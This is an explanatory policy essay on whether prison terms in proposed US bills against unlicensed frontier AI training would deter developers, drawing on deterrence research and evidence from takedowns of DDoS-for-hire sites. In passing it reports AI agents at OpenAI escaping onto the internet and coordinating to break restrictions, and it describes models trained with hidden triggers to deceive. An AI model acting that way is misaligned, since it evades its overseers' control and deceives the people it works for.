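# Would Making Unlicensed Frontier AI Training a Crime Deter Anyone?

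## Frontier training, licences and how punishment deters

Several bills before the United States Congress would tighten government control over the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and at least two of them carry prison terms. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the harsher one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities and pause other advanced development until a new federal department has written rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). For more than half a century, economists and criminologists have studied whether the threat of punishment deters people from breaking the law, though mostly for crimes such as burglary and car theft.

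Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but the November elections changed the outlook. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, wrote that the bill was gaining support ahead of an incoming Democratic majority and would in practice create a permit system for work on advanced AI. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar has already talked of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI.

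Other bills have broader backing. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious ones in early December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by the legislative tracker PRIA. The bill's July text sets a penalty of up to 10 years in prison for wilfully defying an order to stop.

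Opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill mostly complain that it reaches too far. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' own description, AI already in use has traits the bill would forbid. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he calls a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and says it would guarantee that the United States is left behind. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, predicts that China will not stop because America does. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, which predates the bill, argues outright that a ban would be unenforceable, on the grounds that superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge rather than a single product.

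That last argument is weak as it stands. Many people know how to enrich uranium, but governments police the centrifuges. A law against AI training could likewise target the large physical operation it requires, which somebody has to pay for and house.

### What a training run is, and when a law would cover it

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is in effect a file of many billions of numbers. Training is the computation that sets them. A computer runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models and occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

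Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2025, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* puts the chip's price at about $30,000.

A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law covers a training run. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 30,000 H100 chips would reach that in a little over three months. The count includes later rounds of training and other substantial modifications, so a developer could not easily stay under the threshold by splitting one run into several.

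With a numerical threshold, developers know before they start training whether they will exceed it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that if the law instead forbade whatever AI might lead to human extinction, as some proposals would, a court could not apply the test until it was too late to matter. It also argues that nuclear treaties worked because they banned concrete precursors. But the number of operations used to train a model is a weak guide to how dangerous it is, and as methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so dangerous runs could in time fall below it.

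A licensing offence is the crime of doing something without permission that is lawful with it, such as driving or practising medicine without a licence. People who want to do the licensed activity can apply for permission instead of breaking the law or abstaining. How much the law has to rely on the threat of punishment therefore depends on how easy the licence is to get. If permits are quick and cheap, hardly anyone has a reason to go without. If nobody can get one, the offence amounts to a ban, as it would during the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Marcus would prefer a real licence, and approvingly quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre's formula that developers may build more capable systems once they can demonstrate "with high assurance", to an independent authority, that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient.

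Legislators can also require permission at different stages. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would require approval before a developer releases a model. The Sanders–Casar bill would require firms to submit plans before development begins and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

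Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, training stays lawful until the Secretary of Commerce determines that a particular model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and orders its developer to suspend or restrict work on it. The order takes effect when officials serve it, and it binds the company, its affiliates and anyone with actual notice of the order who joins in the forbidden work. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final one at most 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it. The penalty for disobedience is up to $10 million for each day, and wilful disobedience also carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.

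The word "wilful" means prosecutors have to prove what was in the accused person's mind. That should be fairly easy when officials have served an order on the company by name. According to Reason, the criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill also cover reckless violations. Recklessness, a lower standard of guilt than intent, means consciously taking an unjustified risk of breaking the law. The lawyer's case for crisp thresholds goes further and calls for strict liability, under which a developer who crosses the line is liable regardless of intent. Each loosening of the intent requirement makes a conviction more likely, but it also frightens people whose work is lawful but close to the line. Some of them will be doing research that the sponsors would like to see continue.

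### Deterrence, incapacitation and displacement

Deterrence means that people refrain from an offence because they fear punishment. Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, in which a punished offender refrains from offending again, from general deterrence, in which other people refrain because they have learned what the law threatens or have seen it carried out. A law against unlicensed frontier training would have to rely almost entirely on general deterrence, because if a single run could do catastrophic harm, as the bill's sponsors fear, deterring the offender from a second run would be too late.

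Prison also prevents crime through incapacitation, which means removing the offender or the tools, whether or not anyone is afraid of punishment. For example, a burglar in prison can't break into houses. Police remove tools through a takedown, in which they seize the websites, servers or accounts that an illegal service runs on. Governments can get a similar effect by putting pressure on a chokepoint, a supplier or service that offenders need and cannot easily replace.

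Some of the most confident claims about stopping AI development are claims about incapacitation. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing for a worldwide halt, observes that very few companies can make advanced AI chips and concludes that monitoring a small number of key suppliers would suffice to prevent secret production. That may well be right. But if it is, it works on a developer who fears nothing, and the length of the sentence for unlicensed training has little to do with it. (The suppliers are another matter, since a government would presumably need some penalty to make them cooperate.)

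Displacement is offending that moves to another place, method or person instead of stopping. It is easiest where there is a safe haven, a country that will not prosecute or extradite a given offender. Unlicensed training would be displaced if an American company shifted its run to a data centre abroad, or if its researchers and investors moved to a foreign rival. ITIF's objection about China describes something different, because a Chinese laboratory that carries on with its own plans has not moved. An American statute could deter every American developer and leave Chinese training unchanged. That limit on the law's reach might be decisive in judging whether the law is wise, but the threat would still have deterred the people it covered. The sponsors seem to accept the limit. Their bill would have the government seek international agreements, and Casar told reporters that some people, including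 some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without one, according to Roll Call.

The amount of crime that moves elsewhere when police crack down varies widely. In 2019, the criminologist Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed studies of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates police attention on the few street corners and blocks where crime clusters. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests, and nearby streets were more likely to improve than to get worse. But a company that has committed a billion dollars to a training run has more reason to move elsewhere than street offenders, who are often opportunists.

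All this makes enforcement statistics hard to interpret. Suppose an illegal trade shrinks by half after a wave of arrests. Some traders may have quit for fear of punishment, which would be deterrence, but others may be in jail or may have moved their trade to places where it isn't counted.

### Becker's model

The standard account of how a threat works comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* appeared in 1968. Becker treated an offence as a gamble. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the punishment in the same units, and p for the probability of suffering it. The expected value of offending is then

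p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much the person values each outcome. People offend if this comes to more than they could expect from staying within the law. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, and who would otherwise gain nothing, the condition reduces to Y > p × f. In words, a person offends if the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its severity.

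If courts impose a 20-year sentence on 1 per cent of offenders, the expected punishment is 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 years. If they impose a 2-year sentence on half of offenders, it is 0.5 × 2, or 1 year. By this measure, the shorter sentence is five times as strong a deterrent.

The gap widens if people care less about the distant future than about next year, as most do. Suppose an offender gives each year in prison a tenth less weight than the year before. Twenty years then count as about 8.8, and two years as 1.9. The expected punishments become 0.09 and 0.95, so the short, likely sentence is more than ten times as strong a deterrent.

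In this model, a longer sentence can still deter a developer who would accept certain punishment under a shorter one. If a developer would accept three years in prison for an illegal run, a two-year sentence will not deter them even if conviction is certain. A 20-year sentence will deter them once the chance of serving it passes 15 per cent. Legislatures therefore have some reason to set long sentences when the gains from the crime are large. Sanders and Casar chose their 20-year maximum by analogy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, likens it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

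Becker also noticed that a state might be tempted to save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely, since catching people is expensive and raising a penalty on paper costs almost nothing. In the simple version of the model, doubling the penalty, f, deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of being caught, p. The model cannot show whether real people behave that way.

p is the chance of punishment as the would-be offender sees it, which is what criminologists mean by the certainty of punishment. A police force that caught everyone in secret would deter nobody. p is also the product of several chances. If the authorities detect 80 per cent of offences, charge someone in half of those, convict 70 per cent of the people they charge and imprison half of the people they convict, the chance of prison is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 14 per cent. A safe haven can bring that chance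 close to zero even when investigators know the offender's name and address.

### What the research on punishment has found

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence of deterrence is far more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. Summaries tend to omit his qualification that the good support is for the chance of getting caught, which nearly all the research on certainty concerns. Much less is known about whether the chance of conviction or punishment after arrest deters people. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary came to a similar view in *Criminal Deterrence* in 2017. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of decent lawful jobs, and far less that it responds to harsher sentences.

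After terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police guards at Jewish institutions throughout the city. Their placement had nothing to do with local trends in theft, so Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky could isolate the effect of policing fairly cleanly by comparing blocks with guards to blocks without. Car thefts fell by about three quarters on the guarded blocks and hardly changed a short walk away. The guards mostly stood still and arrested few people, so the drop seems to have come from thieves' fear of being caught rather than from thieves being locked up.

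The most telling test of whether severe punishment deters may be what happens when offenders turn 18. In Florida, as in most American states, they then move from juvenile courts to much harsher adult ones. If severity mattered a great deal, offending should drop sharply in the weeks after that birthday. David Lee and McCrary looked for the drop in felony arrest records and found that the odds of offending fell by about 2 per cent, with a margin of error that ruled out a fall of more than 11 per cent.

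Other studies have found that harsher sentences do deter some crime. California's "three strikes" law of 1994 threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that it cut felony arrests in that group by 17 to 20 per cent, a real but modest effect for so drastic a threat. In Italy, a mass pardon in 2006 freed more than 20,000 prisoners on the condition that anyone who reoffended within five years would serve the unexpired part of the old sentence on top of the new one. Francesco Drago and colleagues found that each additional month of unexpired sentence lowered a former prisoner's chance of reoffending by about 1.3 per cent. The people in both studies knew exactly what punishment they faced, which most people do not. When Gary Kleck and colleagues surveyed 1,500 residents of large American counties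 in 2005, they found essentially no relation between how harshly a county punished crime and how harshly its residents thought it did.

Speed of punishment has the least evidence behind it. Under HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, every missed appointment or failed drug test led almost immediately to a few days in jail. In the first trial, 21 per cent of participants were arrested again within a year, against 47 per cent of a comparison group. That result made "swift and certain" punishment popular, but Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then tested the approach at four sites on the mainland and reported in 2016 that it did no better overall than ordinary probation.

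The evidence for specific deterrence is weaker. Damon Petrich and colleagues pooled 116 studies in 2021 and found that, compared with penalties outside prison, custody either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

The evidence that a higher chance of getting caught reduces ordinary crime is quite reliable, since natural experiments in several countries have found the same effect. The finding about severity applies less clearly to a new offence of unlicensed training, which would introduce a penalty where there was none, because it comes mostly from studies in which an already serious penalty became more serious. A legislature that cut the proposed 20 years to 10 would probably lose little deterrence, but these studies don't suggest that it would lose equally little by removing the prison term altogether.

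Most of this research concerns street crime by individuals, many of whom were young, some drunk, and few familiar with the penal code. A frontier developer has lawyers who will read the statute closely, and someone has to sign off on the risk when approving the budget. The developer should therefore fit Becker's model better than a car thief does, and may be more sensitive to the severity of punishment. However, its potential gain is also larger, and corporate crime has its own research literature. Stealing a car takes a minute or two, while a frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so the developer has to expect that the authorities could intervene on any day of the run.

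## The crime defined in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) permanently bans superintelligence, bans any system with a trait that could lead to it, and pauses other advanced AI development. The two bans depend on what a system can do, but the pause depends on a compute threshold, so developers can tell in advance whether it covers them.

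### The forbidden systems and acts

The sponsors changed part of the definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September defined it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text they introduced three weeks later raised the threshold to exceeding human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AI that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks would have met the September definition but might not meet the bill's.

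Either definition would be hard to use in court. Lawyers could dispute which tasks count and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert, and no laboratory can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

The precursor ban would apply earlier, and a single precursor trait would be enough to make a system illegal. Reason quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six such traits. The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and the system modifying its own functions.

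The September summary mentioned only developing and deploying. The bill as introduced bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a precursor system, and it counts use inside the company as deployment. Otherwise, a developer could keep its best model private and use it to help build the next one. The ban on funding covers investors, who have more to lose than a start-up with no assets and may be easier to deter.

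Possession is the most far-reaching of the four. A company that stopped all training on the day the law took effect would still be committing the offence until it deleted the finished model or removed the trait. Anyone can download and run the files of an "open-weight" model, so a ban on possession, read literally, would also cover a student with a copy of one that is good at hacking. Prosecutors would presumably leave the student alone, but they would then be choosing which of a great many offenders to charge.

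The pause has a much clearer boundary. It applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Stan cites. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. About 3,000 H100 chips, worth some $90 million, could reach it in a little over three months. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with at least that much computation, so the pause would stop many developers who are well behind the leaders. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but crossing it there mainly brings extra testing and reporting duties.

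Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the agency took a year to open and its main mortgage rules came into force only in 2014. A developer who obeys would have to wait until the pause ends, and the longer it lasts, the more a developer could gain by cheating.

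Once the pause ended, Stan adds, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI, much as a national bank needs one from the Treasury. Only then would the law create a true licensing offence rather than a ban. Officials could also punish misconduct without a trial if they had the power to suspend or withdraw a charter.

### Recklessness and intent

The bill extends criminal penalties to reckless violations, which matters most for the precursor ban. Suppose a chief scientist starts a training run believing there is a one-in-four chance that the model will be able to automate AI research, and the model turns out to have that ability. A law against knowingly developing such a system would probably not cover the decision to start, because the scientist did not know the model would have the ability. Under a recklessness standard, a jury could convict if it thought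 the risk was substantial and unjustified.

Wilfulness is harder to prove. *Bryan v. United States* (1998) concerned a man who sold guns without a federal licence. The Supreme Court held that a wilful offender must know that the conduct is unlawful, but need not know which law forbids it. Congress uses the word "wilful" when it worries about convicting people who broke a technical rule by mistake.

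Like the FRONTIER Act, Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill to cut American AI off from China would allow prison only for wilful acts. It uses the criminal penalties in export-control law, which allow up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The 20-year maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill is therefore less unusual than headlines suggest, though applying it to recklessness is a bolder step.

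There is a good argument for that step. The sponsors fear that companies will lose control of their systems, and hardly anyone causes such an accident wilfully. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an episode in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A law against wilful harm would not apply to an executive who let something like that happen by cutting corners.

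But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and developers become aware of it by testing. A company that never tests whether its models can deceive people or design pathogens can plead ignorance, whereas testing would create a written record for prosecutors. Courts partly close this loophole by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. But they generally require proof of active steps to avoid finding out, and failing to commission an expensive test may not qualify. The new department's power to monitor systems throughout their life would help more, provided its staff run the tests themselves.

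### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors' comparison of their 20-year maximum with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons is only roughly right. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison, so the Sanders–Casar maximum is lower than the minimum for that crime. It equals the maximum for a different federal crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

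Running a nuclear reactor without a licence is a closer parallel to unlicensed training, since companies can lawfully run reactors with one. The maximum sentence is usually 10 years, or life for people who mean to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and prosecutors have to show that the violation was wilful. Treating a large training run like a reactor would therefore lead to a penalty closer to the FRONTIER Act's. A 20-year maximum makes sense if superintelligence is more like a nuclear bomb, as the sponsors believe, but it fits less well for a company that trains an ordinary model with 10²⁵ operations during the pause. A court could, however, impose less than the maximum.

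### Why a fine may be too cheap

Hawley has also sponsored a bill with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal that relies on fines, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold given by Congress Docket, and would bar developers who refuse to take part from deploying their systems. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's bill summary, *S. 2938*.

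Over 100 days, that minimum comes to $100 million. A model that earns $10 billion a year, roughly the rate of OpenAI's total revenue in mid-2025, would bring in about $2.7 billion over the same period, so the fine would take less than 4 per cent of the revenue. Even if the company kept only a fifth of that revenue after running costs, it would make about $5.5 million a day and could pay the fine with most of that left over.

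The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day would wipe out that profit if the company were certain to pay. If the company thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine, the expected fine would fall to $5 million a day, and by Becker's reasoning breaking the law would still be barely profitable. The European Union avoids part of this problem by setting the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the penalty grows with the company. A share of turnover still does little to deter a start-up that has no turnover yet and expects large profits from its first model.

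Executives must serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a fine. An executive may see $100 million as a reasonable price for releasing a model six months before a rival, but even a one-in-ten chance of five years in prison would matter a great deal to someone who is already wealthy and has a pleasant life to lose. The sponsors are right to want a personal penalty for this offence, though the arithmetic does not show that it must be as long as 20 years.

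Under the September summary, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution. American prosecutors have been wary of destroying large firms since 2002, when a conviction for obstructing justice destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm was left. Executives at a leading AI company might reasonably doubt that the government would dissolve it while government agencies use its models. The threat is more believable against small developers, but they are also the kind that might accept dissolution as a risk of doing business.

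A ban on working in the industry is milder than prison and probably easier to impose. Regulators can often impose one without proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which raises the chance of punishment. The Securities and Exchange Commission already bars people from the securities business, and the Food and Drug Administration excludes people convicted of certain crimes from working for drug companies. AI researchers earn very high salaries for skills that are worth less elsewhere, so a ban would cost them a lot of money.

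### Vague traits and lawful research

The best evidence for Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw today's AI comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced it that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" research, without requiring any particular speed.

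The sponsors could reply that the ban is meant to catch such models, since they regard them as dangerous. That would be consistent with their account of recent incidents, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If the leading companies were all in breach on the first day, prosecutors could hardly charge all of them. They would have to wait while the companies withdrew or modified their models, or announce which violations they would ignore, in which case the announcement would become the real rule.

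A defendant could also ask a court to strike down the definition, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair warning of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to guess how risky a typical offence would be. A defendant could make a similar argument against the bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill is somewhat easier to defend than that law, since it lists specific traits and a jury could examine the actual system. The Court also said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard of risk to real conduct. Still, a serious challenge could delay enforcement for years.

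In 1986 the legal scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that an uncertain legal standard makes some people much more cautious than the law requires, because a little extra caution noticeably reduces their risk. Others go ahead because caution would reduce their risk too little to be worthwhile.

Under a clear threshold, a developer choosing between a frontier run and a smaller, safer one might expect a 30 per cent chance of prosecution for the frontier run and none for the smaller one. If the test were whether the model "could lead to" superintelligence, the developer might expect a 20 per cent chance for the frontier run and 12 per cent for the smaller one. The vaguer test puts both projects at risk, but it gives the developer a much weaker reason to prefer the safer one. The difference in risk falls from 30 percentage points to 8, which may not outweigh the profits from a better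 model.

A university laboratory has no such profits to weigh against the risk, so the same 12 per cent would probably be enough to stop it. Some of the work it gave up would be safety research. In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to behave well under ordinary conditions and misbehave when they met a trigger, to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception, and found that it often did not. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, anyone who repeated the experiment could be developing and possessing a system with a forbidden trait.

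Vagueness in the AI bill would probably weaken the threat to the companies with the most to gain, and also scare off researchers who have little to gain. The main federal anti-hacking law had both effects. Researchers who look for flaws in other people's software complained for years that the law was so broad that they risked prosecution for helping, while the criminals it was aimed at carried on. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

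The drafters could fix much of this while keeping the idea of precursors. They could let the department define each trait by a published test with a passing score, exempt approved safety research, and give companies a fixed period to bring existing models into line. They could also borrow the FRONTIER Act's method and punish people only after officials have told them that a particular system is illegal. That would remove nearly all doubt about what the law requires. But the dangerous model may already exist when the notice arrives, so the computation threshold would still have to deter people from starting.

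### The sponsors' case and the next Congress

Sanders and Casar argue that voluntary restraint has failed. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than they could make it safe, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to back up the promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its own limits according to its tolerance for risk. Some of the industry's employees agree. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course and supports a ban.

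Each of these companies may be reluctant to stop because it expects the others to continue. A criminal law could change that expectation in a way their promises cannot. If the threat of prison convinces all of them that their American rivals will stop too, each loses less by obeying, and the threat doesn't have to be as frightening to deter them. This only works if everyone can tell what the law forbids, which is another reason to prefer the threshold to the traits.

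The full bill will struggle to pass even with a Democratic majority. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take two thirds of both chambers. In September President Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The sponsors also cannot count on every group that campaigns for AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

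Bills with sponsors in both parties offer an easier compromise. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, and would require companies to build the technical means to comply, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it would let developers train until officials intervene.

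Casar's "skinny bill" would narrow the prohibition to AI that builds better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Casar told a podcast in November that the bill might attract Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced plans for a bill with a temporary ban on "recursive AI", as reported in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

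The narrower bill would be easier to pass but harder to draft. When the podcast's interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason notes that the act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a legislator has to say when assistance becomes self-improvement. One option is to require companies to get a named person's approval before an AI system starts a large training run or changes the design of its successor. A prosecutor could then check whether someone had signed, but a company could comply even if its staff barely understood the changes they approved.

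## Takedowns of paid cyberattack services and online drug markets

No government has enforced a ban on frontier training, so evidence about whether one would deter anyone has to come from other offences. Websites that sell cyberattacks are a good first case because their owners break the law with computers and for profit, often from another country. Researchers can also count the attacks each week, which is impossible for most crimes. American authorities alone have seized more than 100 of these sites' web addresses since 2018, but the trade continues.

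### What booters sell, and to whom

A "booter" is a website that customers pay to knock a target of their choice offline. It uses a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send the target more traffic than its connection can carry. About $20 buys a month of unlimited ten-minute attacks, according to *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. These attacks can disconnect a household, a school or a poorly defended business, but rarely a major website.

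Booter customers need no technical skill. In the most common method, the booter sends short requests to badly configured servers around the world and forges the return address, so the servers send much longer replies to the victim. Engineers call these servers reflectors, and their owners usually don't know they are taking part. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks from four booters in 2018 and aimed them at their own equipment. Packages costing $20 or less produced up to 7 gigabits of traffic a second, several times what a fast home connection can carry. A premium package at about $179 reached 20 gigabits a second, roughly a quarter of what the seller had advertised.

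Most customers seem to be young. They typically want to throw an opponent out of an online game or stop an exam at their school. Running or using a booter is a crime almost everywhere, but many buyers believe that what they are doing is legal. Owners often start as customers, and most earn very little, though two men in Israel reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years from a booter called vDOS. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) notes that booter owners interviewed by researchers in 2014 were unconcerned about the police.

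### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough evaluation of a police operation against booters. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains, or web addresses, belonging to 48 of the largest booters. About half of all working booters went offline. American prosecutors charged six people, and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December.

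Some of the researchers had helped the police prepare the operation, which gave the team unusually good data. The researchers hosted the warning page shown to anyone who tried to visit a seized domain, and by the end of July 2023 they had logged 20.7 million requests to it. They estimated visits to other booters using a commercial web-traffic service. They counted attacks using four sources that together held more than 47 million records. Two were networks of decoy servers that imitate reflectors and log the attack requests they receive. The others were alerts from the security company Netscout and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. The team also read 1,704 forum posts and more than 34,000 messages from booters' channels on the messaging app Telegram.

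Of the 48 booters that lost a domain in December, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. Most used almost the same name with a different ending. All 11 that lost a domain in May returned, after a median of 42 hours. Some owners gave their subscribers extra days to make up for the interruption.

The operation was highly successful at reducing visits to the sites it targeted. Their new domains drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones had, and the replacements that owners set up after May attracted almost no visitors.

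Attacks fell much less, and only for a while. The December seizures cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent. Netscout's weekly count of reflection attacks dropped from roughly 100,000 to 70,000. Within about six weeks the numbers had recovered, and in one of the decoy networks they rose above their earlier level. The May seizures had no clear effect in any of the four sources.

Even the December result may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sources also recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

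Customers who left the seized booters could switch to others. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. They didn't grow much after December, though. Small new sites made up for most of the loss, and some customers may have switched to other methods of attack. A few owners also moved to registrars outside the United States, where the FBI couldn't seize their domains as easily. US registrars held 88 per cent of the domains seized in December, but 69 per cent of those seized in May. The sample is small, but the drop is consistent with displacement.

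### Did attacks fall after the 2018 takedown?

Four years earlier, on 19 December 2018, the FBI had also seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Two research teams reached different conclusions about the effect.

Kopp and colleagues studied four months of traffic through two internet providers and a large exchange, where networks pass data to each other. Requests to reflectors fell sharply after the seizures. At the exchange, traffic to one common type of reflector dropped to less than a quarter of its previous level over the following 30 days. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of victims fell significantly. One of the seized booters was among the million most popular websites again within three days, using an address registered six months earlier and kept in reserve. Its customers' old passwords still worked. The researchers believe that seizing the websites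 did little for victims because the reflectors stayed online for others to use.

Collier and colleagues used five years of attack records from decoy servers to model how many attacks to expect each week, given the long-term trend and the time of year. They then measured how far the actual number fell short. They estimated that the 2018 takedown cut attacks by 32 per cent and that the effect lasted ten weeks. The table compares their estimates for this and four other events with those for the later seizures.

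| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other police actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
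| Seizure of 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | no clear change | none | Vu and colleagues |

The longer record makes the ten-week estimate more believable than the finding of no effect, since four months of data are not enough to separate a takedown's effect from the usual winter pattern. But the researchers reached that estimate by first looking for periods when attacks were unusually low and then matching them to events in the news. Police action against booters makes the news quite often, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

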